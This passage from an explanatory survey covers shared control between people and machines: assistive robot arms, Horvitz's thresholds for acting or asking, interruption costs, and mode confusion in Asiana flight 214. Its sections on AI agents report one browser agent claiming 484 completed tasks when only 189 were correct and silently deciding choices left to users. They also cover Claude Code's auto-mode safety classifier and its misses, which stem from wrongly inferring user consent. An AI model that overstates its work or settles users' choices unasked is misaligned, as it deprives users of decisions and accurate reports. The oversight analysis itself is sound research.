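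Dragan and Srinivasa propose that α should rise with the robot's confidence in its prediction. Confidence could be the probability from Bayes' rule. In their experiment they used a simpler measure, 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is a cut-off beyond which confidence is zero. If D were four steps, the robot in the example would give no help at the start, when both cups are five steps away, and its confidence would reach 0.5 when the predicted cup was two steps away.

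The designer also chooses how strongly α responds to confidence. A timid rule increases the help gradually and never takes over completely, whereas an aggressive one takes over soon after confidence passes a threshold. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that a blend cannot trap the arm in one place, except in contrived cases, such as when the robot always pushes directly against the person with exactly enough weight to cancel every command.

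### Helping before the goal is certain

Blending has a weakness when objects stand close together. The robot must pick the likeliest goal before it can help, and it may not have a clear favourite until the hand has almost arrived. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by choosing the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals:

expected cost of an action = sum over goals of P(goal) × cost of reaching that goal after the action

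At the start of the example, both cups are five steps away and equally likely. A step forward leaves four steps to either cup. A step left leaves four to the red cup and six to the blue one, an average of five, which is no better than staying still. The robot should therefore go forward, even though nothing yet indicates which cup the person wants. If the hand were level with the cups and midway between them, a step toward one would take it equally far from the other, and the robot would need the person to show a preference.

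The full method also adds a penalty for departing from the person's command, because earlier studies suggested that people like to keep control. It allows for many ways of grasping one object, 16 in one of the paper's examples, and uses the lowest cost among them as the cost of the goal. Finding the best action exactly would take far too much computation, so the software approximates it by choosing each action as though it will learn the true goal one step later. A robot working this way never moves just to test what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues think this suits shared control, since the person constantly supplies evidence and would probably dislike being tested.

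### Faster, but not always preferred

In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, eight students moved a robot arm by moving their own bodies in front of a sensor. Each had to grasp the farther of two objects, with timid help in some trials and aggressive help in others. Some tasks were easy, and others put the object at the limit of reach. In half of the tasks, the experimenters gave the robot the right goal. In the other half, the robot headed for the nearer, wrong object until the person's movement had come closer to the right one.

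Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. A wrong prediction added 30 seconds and a difficult task added 23. Aggressive help was 19 seconds slower than timid help overall, but only because the experimenters had made the robot predict the wrong goal half the time. On difficult tasks where the robot predicted the right goal, every participant was faster with aggressive help. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that aggressive help would save time overall if the robot were wrong in fewer than 16% of cases.

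People usually preferred the faster version. But on easy tasks where the robot had inferred the right goal, some chose timid help although it took slightly longer, because they felt more in control. Some participants with aggressive help followed the robot's movement without realizing that they were no longer steering. They were content because the arm was doing what they intended, but their confusion about who was in control would matter as soon as the robot made a mistake.

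These results help explain a conflict between two older experiments. In one, the task was hard and automation saved a lot of time, and people preferred to click on a goal and let the software do everything. In the other, by Kim and colleagues, people with spinal cord injuries preferred to operate an assistive arm manually, which took about as long as using the automatic mode. On this account, people give up control when doing so saves them enough time.

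The study by Javdani and colleagues did not fit that pattern, although they had expected it to. Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with blending and once with the newer method, which helps toward all the goals. The newer method was significantly faster and needed significantly less joystick input. Participants could tell that it was faster, but their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the newer method). One participant said the newer method was a little quicker after some practice, but still disliked the feeling that it had a mind of its own.

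With ten people, this lean toward blending was not statistically significant, so the study gives no firm evidence that people prefer less help. It does show that greater speed was not enough to make these participants prefer the newer method overall. The recordings suggest why. Some participants who liked the newer method let the robot do most of the work and only nudged it toward the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot. In one recording, the participant would have pushed against it even if it had identified the right object from the start, which suggests that they disagreed with its route. This participant was still faster with the newer method.

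Participants also said they might come to like it with more practice, and nobody had told them how either method worked. A robot whose movements made its own goal clear might have surprised them less. Neither experiment is strong evidence about people who would depend on such an arm every day, since they would have far more time to get used to the help and more reason to care about who is in control.

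### When the inference goes wrong

Bayes' rule divides 100% of the probability among the goals on the list, even if none of them is right. Suppose that the person in the example wants a napkin five steps to the left, but the software's list has only the cups. The first two pushes to the left raise the red cup to 98%. The third takes the hand past the red cup. That is an unlikely move for someone who wants either cup, but slightly less so for the red one, so the estimate rises to 99%. The estimate is still 99% after the fourth push, when the hand is well on its way to the napkin and the robot is trying to steer it back.

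The robot has not accounted for how badly both goals explain the movements. Someone moving the joystick at random would be about eight times as likely to push left four times as someone who wanted the red cup. A robot could detect the problem by checking whether any goal on its list explains the person's behaviour reasonably well. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that does this. When no known goal fits, the system returns control to the person, observes how they do the task without interference, and adds the new goal to its list. In a case study and a user study, it helped about as well as one would want when the goal was on the list, and did better than earlier methods when it was not. However, people get no help with a new task until they have demonstrated it.

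A wrong model of human error does harm even when the list is complete. The table above assumes β = 1. For a person with a tremor, 0.5 might be more accurate, and the same three movements would then justify only 88% confidence in the red cup, not 98%. Software that used β = 1 for this person would act too confidently on slips. Real joysticks make this worse because the software reads them many times a second. A single slip can last for several readings, and a model that treats each reading as a separate decision counts that slip several times.

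People also depart from the model systematically. Dragan and Srinivasa saw participants move one joint of the arm at a time, which made the task simpler for them but produced paths that were inefficient under a model based on distance. The model also works poorly when one object is behind another. Someone reaching for the near object is also on the best route to the far one, so the two stay equally likely, and a small sideways wobble then lowers the near object's probability more. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this to crossing a crowded room to speak to someone at the back and being intercepted by people who think you are coming to see them.

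Dragan and Srinivasa's comparison of two simple predictors suggests that even a crude model is useful. The first predictor always chose the object nearest the person's current position. The second also considered where the movement had begun, and it identified the right object for significantly more of the movement. The test put the first predictor at a disadvantage because the target was always the farther object, but Dragan and Srinivasa calculated that the second would have done better even after a generous allowance for that.

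In the third kind of failure, the robot's help can make a person's goal harder to infer. Javdani and colleagues' model assumes that people steer as if the robot were not helping, but people notice the help and adapt. One of their participants never pushed the joystick along one axis in any trial with the newer method, because the robot always moved toward the objects in that direction anyway. Joystick input like this gives less evidence about the person's goal. Dragan and Srinivasa found that people moved less precisely with aggressive help, which also made their goals harder to predict.

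When a person resists the robot, they may object to its goal or only to its route. Dragan and Srinivasa's participants quickly pushed the other way when the robot headed for the wrong object. This lowered the robot's confidence and returned control to them, and software could detect the pattern early. But the push looks much the same when a participant dislikes the robot's route to the right object, and a predictor that considers only goals may take it as evidence that they want a different one. Javdani and colleagues suggested modelling the interaction as a game in which the robot allows for the person's reaction to its help, but left that for later work.

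### Learning how to help from data

Designers can avoid some of these assumptions by having software learn how to help. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine trained a neural network by trial and error to estimate how well each available action would turn out, given the machine's situation and the person's command. The software then chose the action closest to the person's command from those that were good enough. They tested it on a spacecraft-landing game and a real quadcopter. The method doesn't require a list of goals or a formula for human error, but it does require a signal of success to learn from and a lot of practice.

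People do not have the patience for that much practice, so researchers often use simulated users instead. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement* (2021), for example, describes software that learned to combine human and robot commands for reaching and grasping. The software outperformed direct control, but it was tested only with simulated users. Such tests can include joystick mistakes, but they cannot show whether people would come to resent the help, as they unexpectedly did in Javdani and colleagues' study.

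Newer systems use vision-language models, which are neural networks trained on both images and text. Such a model can take in a picture of the situation, a written instruction and a record of recent actions, so the designer no longer has to specify every possible goal and its cost function. But the model's assumptions are harder to inspect than a value of β, so researchers have to judge it by how often its predictions are right, which depends heavily on what they ask it to predict.

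### Predicting when people step in

A person using an AI agent that operates a web browser has usually typed in the goal. But the agent lacks details they left out, such as the brand of toothpaste they like, and any sign that they are about to object. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (February 2026), Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues recorded when people step in and trained vision-language models to predict it.

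Twenty people aged 20 to 30 each did 20 tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Half the tasks were standard, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and participants chose the other half. Control was traded: the agent highlighted each action before taking it, and the person could let it continue, pause it or take over. The study produced 400 recordings with 2,748 agent steps and, according to the paper, 1,476 human steps. The paper's per-task averages imply only about 500 human steps, so the figure of 1,476 is doubtful.

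People stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong thing, got stuck in a loop, or reached menus and captchas it could not handle, and sometimes to prevent a mistake they could not undo. They also stepped in when the agent had followed its instructions correctly. Participants often realized they had a preference only when they saw the agent going against it, and no method could have reliably inferred such a preference from the original instruction.

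Guo and colleagues describe each person's behaviour with four measures. An intervention here is an unbroken run of human steps. For example, if the agent does steps 1–3 and 6–8 of a ten-step task and the person does steps 4–5 and 9–10, the person intervenes twice.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | interventions divided by all steps | 2 / 10 = 0.2 |
| Intensity | human steps divided by agent steps | 4 / 6 = 0.67 |
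| Position | average place of the human steps in the task, where 1 is the end | 0.7 |
| Handback rate | share of interventions after which the agent acts again | 1 / 2 = 0.5 |

The handback rate is the most relevant measure for joint control because it records whether a person who has taken over returns the task to the machine, but it does not record why. Someone who loses patience with the agent and finishes the job alone scores zero, as does someone who is happy with its work and makes the final click themselves.

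An algorithm used these measures to sort the participants into four groups, a number the researchers had fixed in advance. "Takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, and tended to keep control. "Hands-on" users stepped in often and alternated with the agent. "Collaborative" users made short, early corrections and consistently handed the task back. "Hands-off" users let the agent work alone. The paper describes the groups' handback rates only as low, medium or high. The study had only 20 participants, so the boundaries between groups could easily shift in a larger sample.

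Each model was given the task history, a screenshot with a text description of the page, and the agent's proposed next action, and had to predict whether the person would step in. The test set had 251 steps, and people intervened at about one in seven of them. In the table below, recall is the share of real interventions that the model predicted, and precision is the share of its predicted interventions that were real.

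| Model | Steps classified correctly | Recall | Precision | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict "no intervention" | 85.3% | 0% | none predicted | 0 |
| Always predict an intervention | 14.7% | 100% | 14.7% | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 21.6% | 18.2% | 0.147 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.1% | 32.4% | 17.9% | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 43.2% | 21.3% | 0.262 |
| Gemma 27B, before training | 23.9% | 91.9% | 15.4% | 0.187 |
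| Gemma 27B, trained on the recordings | 85.3% | 21.6% | 50.0% | 0.303 |

Guo and colleagues report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. The lower figure is Gemma's rise from 23.9% to 85.3%. Gemma's accuracy started low because, before training, it predicted an intervention at most steps. After training, it had exactly the same accuracy as a rule that never predicts an intervention. Its real gain was in precision. The percentages imply that it flagged 16 steps, was right about eight of them, and missed 29 of the 37 interventions. Gemini correctly predicted twice as many interventions as Gemma but raised about 59 false alarms.

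The timing score, meant to capture what accuracy misses, rewards a prediction at the exact step where the person intervened and subtracts points for earlier false alarms. Trained Gemma only just beat Claude on this score, although Claude had not been trained on the recordings. The score needs some caution because the printed formula would give about 0.68 to a model that never predicted an intervention, yet the paper reports 0, so the researchers must have applied some further rule.

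The researchers then put a smaller trained model, adapted to the user's group, into a working agent that asked for input only when it predicted that the user would intervene. Sixteen people used it and rated it 36.8% higher, on average over six questions, than the original participants had rated the earlier agent. Only four of the sixteen had used both agents. They were the only ones of the original 20 participants who accepted an invitation to return, and people who disliked the first agent may have been less likely to come back. The other twelve were new, so they couldn't compare the two. The ratings are encouraging, but a fair test would randomly assign people to one of the agents and also check whether the tasks were done correctly.

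Another problem with learning from recorded interventions is that people do not always step in when they should. If a participant missed a mistake, the model learned that no input was needed at that step. Guo and colleagues left the hands-off group out of the training and the tests because it never intervened, so an agent trained this way has no examples of when to consult the people who watch it least.

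## Deciding when to act, ask, interrupt or stay silent

Half of the interventions that the trained Gemma model predicted in the browser study actually happened. If an agent stopped to ask the user each time it predicted one, half of its questions would be unnecessary. That may be acceptable if the other half prevent serious mistakes, but not if they only save a click. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) sets out a general way to weigh the benefit of asking against the disruption, for software in which either the person or the program can take the initiative.

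### Thresholds for asking and acting

The analysis starts from p, the estimated probability that the person has a certain goal, such as scheduling a meeting. The software can act on the goal, ask about it or stay silent, and the person either has the goal or does not. Each of the six combinations gets a utility, a number for how good that outcome is for the person. The expected utility of an option is the average of its two utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

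EU(option) = p × (utility if the goal is present) + (1 − p) × (utility if it is absent)

Suppose that acting is worth 1 if the goal is present and 0 if it is absent, and that silence is worth 0 and 1. Asking is worth 0.8 and 0.7, because a question slightly delays someone who wants the help and bothers someone who does not. Then:

EU(act) = p

EU(silence) = 1 − p

EU(ask) = 0.8p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.1p

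The best option changes where two of these are equal. Silence and asking tie when 1 − p = 0.7 + 0.1p, which gives p = 0.3/1.1, or about 0.27. Asking and acting tie when 0.7 + 0.1p = p, which gives p = 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The software should stay silent when p is below 0.27, ask between 0.27 and 0.78, and act above that. If it couldn't ask, it would switch from silence to action at 0.5.

Now suppose that a wrong action is worth −5 because it deletes something the person needed. The expected utility of acting becomes p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5, which ties with asking at p = 5.7/5.9, or about 0.97. (Horvitz puts utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, but stretching the scale to include −5 does not affect the method.)

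| p | Silence | Ask | Act | Act, if a mistake costs −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.10 | −4.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −2.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The utilities also change with the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the person is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. Inaction does more harm when the person is in a hurry, which lowers it. Concentration can also reduce the value of asking. If that value falls to 0.5 and 0.4, asking is never the best option in the first version of the example, and the software should go straight from silence to action at a probability of 0.5.

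All of this depends on p being right. In the earlier two-cup example, the robot's confidence in the red cup was 98% under one assumption about the person's steadiness and 88% under another. If a mistake had a value of −5, the robot would act at 98% and ask at 88%.

### LookOut

Horvitz's team at Microsoft built this analysis into LookOut, an assistant for the Outlook email and calendar program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to check their calendar or make an appointment. It used a text classifier that the team had initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut then compared the probability with the two thresholds. Users could change the utilities behind the thresholds or set the thresholds directly.

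Above the upper threshold, LookOut worked out the date and time from the text, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct. It allowed for the date of the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today. If it could not identify a day, it showed the most likely week. Horvitz recommends more generally that software do less when uncertain, but do it correctly, so the person has little to undo.

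Between the thresholds, LookOut asked whether the user wanted help. In one mode, an animated character asked aloud and listened for answers such as "sure" or "go away". If the user ignored it, the character waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want the help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

LookOut also had to time its offers, because people want to read a message before they deal with it. The team measured how long users spent on a message before calling up the scheduling service themselves. This time rose with the length of the message and then levelled off, and LookOut delayed its offers to match. It could also learn an individual's timing from their behaviour. The paper shows how to build such an assistant, but Horvitz gives no figures for how often LookOut guessed correctly or whether it saved anyone time.

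### Measuring the cost of an interruption

The utility of asking depends heavily on what the person is doing. Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, estimated this cost in money. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a given interruption in a given state, and averaged the answers over the states the person might be in:

expected cost = sum over states of P(state) × cost of this interruption in that state

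Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone would pay $4 to avoid a phone call when very busy, $1 when moderately busy and nothing when free. If the probabilities of those states are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, a call has an expected cost of $1.70, and the software should put it through only if the call is worth more than that. A silent thumbnail on the screen is less disruptive than a call, so the same news may justify a thumbnail but not a call. *Sidekick*, a 2026 prototype by Chang, Xu and colleagues, uses this less disruptive kind of signal for AI agents. A small window changes colour as errors accumulate, and the agent pauses if the errors continue.

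To learn the probabilities, Horvitz and Apacible filmed two colleagues at work for five hours each while software logged their computer activity, calendar, head position and the sound in the room. The colleagues then watched the recordings and marked when an interruption would have been low, medium or high in disruptiveness. A model trained on 85% of the two-second slices classified the rest correctly 73% of the time for one person and 64% for the other, compared with 53% and 37% for always guessing that person's most common state. Without the camera and microphone, accuracy fell only to 69% and 63%.

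These results probably overstate the model's accuracy. Horvitz and Apacible drew the test slices at random, and the first person's state changed only 202 times in 9,384 slices, so almost every test slice had near-identical neighbours in the training data. When they tested each person's model on the other person, it was right only 28% and 32% of the time, worse than guessing the most common state. A model trained on three people did better, at 55% and 66%.

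Hours of labelling are a lot to ask of every user. Horvitz, Koch and Apacible's *BusyBody* instead occasionally interrupted people during a training phase to ask how interruptible they were, and learned partly from their answers how disruptive interruptions would be.

### When to wait

Often the best choice is to delay a message briefly. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, analyse a policy of holding a message until the person is free or a time limit runs out, whichever comes first. They examined 4,803 busy spells among 113 users of an experimental telephone system at Microsoft. The average spell lasted 43 seconds, and most ended within a minute or two.

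The time limit is reached when waiting one more second would lose more than it is expected to save. The loss is the drop in the message's value over that second. The expected saving is the cost of an interruption multiplied by the chance that the person becomes free in that second. If busy spells end at a steady rate and last 43 seconds on average, that chance is about 1 in 43. If an interruption costs $1, waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay costs less than about 2.3 cents a second.

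A reminder about a meeting in ten minutes loses almost no value if delayed at first, so the software can hold it. As the meeting approaches, each second of delay costs more, and once a second costs more than 2.3 cents, the software should interrupt even if the person is still busy. Achloptas and Horvitz add that if a message will lose most of its value in a short burst and little after that, waiting through the burst until the person is free can cost less than interrupting just before it. The software therefore has to compare the total cost of both plans.

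The 43-second figure depends on what counts as busy. Users had defined this themselves through rules about which program was active and whether anyone was talking, so some busy periods may have ended just because a person switched windows. A system following the rule also has no reason to wait when the person is unlikely to become free in time. The captain of flight 006 was not going to become less busy while his airspeed was falling, so a warning system using this rule should have interrupted him at once.

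### Why most alarms for rare events are false

In the invented example of a mind-wandering detector, half of the alarms were false even though drivers' minds wandered 20% of the time. The share of false alarms gets much higher when the event is rare, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives real error rates from which we can calculate how much. Claude Code is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) checks the riskier kinds of action before they run. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage rechecks what was flagged.

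The first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Both stages together flagged 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. Anthropic does not say how common dangerous actions are. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 actions would include 100 dangerous ones.

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions flagged, of 100 | 93 | 83 |
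| Harmless actions flagged, of 99,900 | about 8,490 | about 400 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.1% | 17% |

Even after the second stage has removed 95% of the false alarms, five out of six of those left are false. The price was ten more missed dangers in every hundred. (The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.)

If a person had to check every alarm and each check took 30 seconds, using the first stage alone would take them 46 minutes for each real danger they found, while using both stages would take about three. People who get mostly false alarms come to expect the next one to be false, which lowers their own estimate of p, and they respond more slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. It is a reasonable response to the average alarm, but a real alarm looks the same as a false one. Some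 people disable the alarm, as drivers did with lane-departure warnings they found annoying.

Anthropic avoids much of this by sending the alarms to the agent instead of the person. A blocked agent looks for a safer way to do the task, so a false alarm usually causes one retry and the person never sees it. The person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

### Approval fatigue

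An agent that asks permission before every action is like an alarm at its most sensitive setting. It never misses a dangerous action, but if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 999 of every 1,000 prompts are unnecessary. Claude Code's original default came close to this. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it asked users to approve every file write and shell command, so they could not start a long task and walk away.

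Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users have to judge whether each of an agent's steps is safe while trying to get their own work done, and that the agent produces steps faster than anyone can review them properly.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post reported 93%. Neither number is proof of fatigue, since an attentive person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. A stronger hint is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they do push back on some questions. But they may reject plans more often because they have opinions about them, or because a plan is wrong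 more often than a single command.

Anthropic's stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a special test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. They also gave the same commands to auto mode. The published figures imply these four outcomes:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
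|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose by clicking "approve". Programmers who could lose a week of their own work would probably read more carefully. The testers who clicked fastest may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would explain part of the decline. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss, and it undermines the assumption that a person who must approve every step is really supervising.

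Anthropic reports that 62% of users had already either used a mode that bypasses permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. For these users, auto mode adds a check where there had been little or none.

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article in The Decoder, reports figures that Anthropic published in early 2026. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to letting the agent run and stepping in when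 something goes wrong.

That interpretation is plausible, but the figures also fit other explanations. People who dislike the agent are unlikely to reach 750 sessions, and experienced users may set harder tasks in which more goes wrong. Longer runs also leave more time for an interruption, and Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of run length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. A higher interruption rate also does not measure whether people interrupted at the right moments, such as before the agent deleted a database rather than after.

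In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because another model graded the harm.

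### Pausing for a real choice

Even when an action is safe, an agent may need to ask first because the choice belongs to the user. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Morae* with blind and low-vision people, who cannot easily check the screen for options the agent passed over. When one participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, the agent put one in the basket without mentioning that other flavours cost the same and that some had better ratings.

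Four participants spent a week using an agent for everyday web tasks. The agent reported completing 484 tasks but did only 189 correctly. In 113 cases it made a mistake. In the other 182 it settled something the user had left open. Of those requests, 107 lacked necessary details, such as a travel date, and 75 had several options that fitted equally well. When interviewed about a sample of these tasks, the participants had almost never realized that there had been a choice.

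Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that pauses at such points. At each step, GPT-4o lists possible ambiguities in the request and checks them against the page and the actions so far. The agent carries on unless one of them matters. In that case, it first makes sure it has enough information to ask a useful question, for instance by sorting the drinks by price before asking about flavour. Then it pauses and shows the options as buttons or text fields that work with a screen reader.

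The researchers tested Morae on 256 tasks, half of which required a pause, and ran each task three times. The agent succeeded if it paused at exactly the right step or, where no pause was needed, finished without one. They compared it with Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, and with simpler versions of their own system.

| Agent | Success, pause needed | Success, no pause needed | Precision of pauses | Recall of pauses |
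|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to pause when unsure | 18.0% | 33.1% | 60.0% | 18.6% |
| Checks for ambiguity at every step | 41.1% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 57.9% |
| Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 59.7% | 69.8% |

Telling the agent to ask when unsure barely worked, because it seldom recognized when it should be unsure. Checking for choices at every step found more of the real ones but led to many premature questions. Morae improved on both methods by gathering information first. It did better than Operator when a pause was needed but worse when none was, so its overall success rate was only slightly higher (55.2% against 53.1%).

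The percentages imply that Morae paused needlessly in about 38% of the tasks that required no pause, compared with about 22% for Operator. Half of the test tasks contained a real choice. If only one in ten did, and Morae behaved the same way, about one in six of its pauses would be justified. Asking users too often about flavours could cause the same fatigue as asking them too often about commands.

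In a separate study, ten blind and low-vision people used Morae, Operator and an agent that never paused for choices. Peng and colleagues report that participants completed more tasks, chose options closer to their preferences and felt more in control with Morae than with the other two agents. For someone who cannot see the alternatives, learning about them may be worth an unnecessary pause. A sighted user watching the same screen might want fewer pauses.

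### The risk of asking less

The argument for asking fewer questions is that people answer poorly when they are asked many. In Anthropic's experiment, asking a tester about the commands that auto mode had allowed would have caught only six more of the 1,053. But the machine now decides which questions reach the person, who can't correct choices they never see. A classifier that misjudges one kind of request can also make the same error for everyone who phrases a request that way.

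Auto mode's misses show one such pattern. In most of the cases Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous action but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes, the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every version did more harm than good. As with Morae and the sparkling water, the agent has to judge how much the user meant to decide with a short request.

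Horvitz's thresholds suggest a partial safeguard, in which the machine decides whether to ask based on how much harm a mistake would do as well as how likely it is. Auto mode partly works this way. It lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, because programmers can reverse those edits, but blocks it from sending confidential data outside, whatever the user seems to have agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Such rules need only a rough estimate of how much harm an action could do, which is often easier to estimate than what the person wants.

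Mitchell and colleagues would do more to keep reviewers attentive, through deliberate pauses at important moments, rotation of reviewers and training to recognize fatigue. These measures are compatible with Anthropic's classifier, which removes routine prompts and so leaves people more time for the rest. But showing fewer prompts may not be enough to make people read them. Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. Even an alert programmer may not work out what a long shell command would destroy, so stating the consequence in plain words might help more than showing fewer prompts.

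## Showing which mode the machine is in

A programmer who gives Claude Code the same request twice can get different results if the agent's mode has changed, for example from manual approval to auto mode. A more familiar example is typing a password, where the same keystrokes can produce the right or wrong one depending on whether Caps Lock is on.

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) uses "mode confusion" for cases where a machine is in a different mode from the one its operator assumes. Mode confusion often leads to an automation surprise, in which the machine does something the operator's mental model (their working idea of how it behaves) did not predict.

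People seldom lose track of a mode they have just chosen. They are more likely to lose track when the machine changes mode by itself, for instance on reaching a set altitude, or when something they do for another reason triggers a change. They can also forget a mode that has been on for hours. In October 2024, the New Zealand Navy's survey ship *Manawanui* ran onto a reef off Samoa and sank. An official inquiry found that the bridge crew had not realized the autopilot was on.

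### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the pilot flying the plane had unintentionally switched off automatic airspeed control, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the mode change.

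The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still training on the 777. The man beside him was on his first flight as an instructor, and a first officer watched from a third seat. The weather was clear, but the radio signal that normally guides aircraft down the correct slope was out of service.

The 777's autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers, has five modes. It adjusts the thrust to keep the airspeed the pilots have selected only in speed mode (SPD on the display). In thrust mode (THR), it supplies the power for the climb or descent that the autopilot is flying. In HOLD, its motors release the levers, which stay where the pilot leaves them. In *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, the NTSB investigator Roger Cox explains that Boeing added HOLD so that pilots could adjust the thrust without disengaging the autothrottle, which older models required.

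Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* reprints the NTSB's account of the approach. Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was about 400 feet too high. The pilot had just set the autopilot's target altitude to 3,000 feet in case the crew had to abandon the landing and climb. He then selected "flight level change", apparently to descend faster. This mode takes the aircraft to the target altitude, which was now above it. The thrust levers moved forward and the autopilot began to raise the nose for a climb, although the aircraft was still descending. A minute earlier, when the target was still 1,800 feet, selecting the same mode would have produced a descent.

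The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Moving them by hand also put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode he had not selected.

| Time | Event | Autothrottle mode | Airspeed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:26 | Pilot selects flight level change | SPD, then THR | 172 |
| 11:26:33 | Levers reach idle | THR, then HOLD | 165–169 |
| 11:27:15 | Aircraft passes 500 feet | HOLD | 137, the selected speed |
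| 11:27:31 | Aircraft passes 219 feet | HOLD | 122 |
| 11:27:39 | Caution chime sounds at 124 feet | HOLD | 114 |
| 11:27:43 | Instructor pushes the levers forward | HOLD, then THR | about 110 |
| 11:27:50 | Aircraft hits the seawall | THR | 106 |

The display did show the change at the top of each pilot's main screen, where HOLD replaced THR in green letters. A green box surrounded the word for ten seconds, and HOLD stayed on the screen after the box disappeared. While the box was showing, the instructor said "speed", and the pilot answered with a target of 137 knots and entered it, although the system no longer controlled speed. He then asked for his flight director, which shows pilots how to steer, to be turned off.

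All three pilots told investigators they had expected the autothrottle to engage and keep the selected speed. The pilot flying believed it would resume control whenever he let go of the levers. He also counted on "wake-up", a safety feature that engages the autothrottle when the airspeed stays below a threshold for one second. The threshold on this approach was 124 knots, and the aircraft slowed past it roughly 20 seconds before impact, but wake-up did not activate because it does not work in HOLD.

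This belief also affected where the crew looked. William Bramble, an NTSB specialist in human performance, said in a talk reported by the Flight Safety Foundation that the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low airspeed and the pilot flying took at least 24. He explained that people look less often at something they expect a machine to control, especially when they are busy. The airspeed indicator was working, so the crew could have discovered the problem without understanding HOLD.

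The pilot's mistake was common at Asiana, judging by investigators' interviews with a handful of the people who trained its pilots. When asked what the autothrottle would do after the same sequence of actions, two instructors correctly said that it would stay in HOLD, and one did not know. Another, asked a slightly simpler version of the question, said that the levers would advance again once the pilot released them. A simulator instructor who had taught Asiana pilots since 2006 did not know about the exception to wake-up until Boeing updated its manual in 2012.

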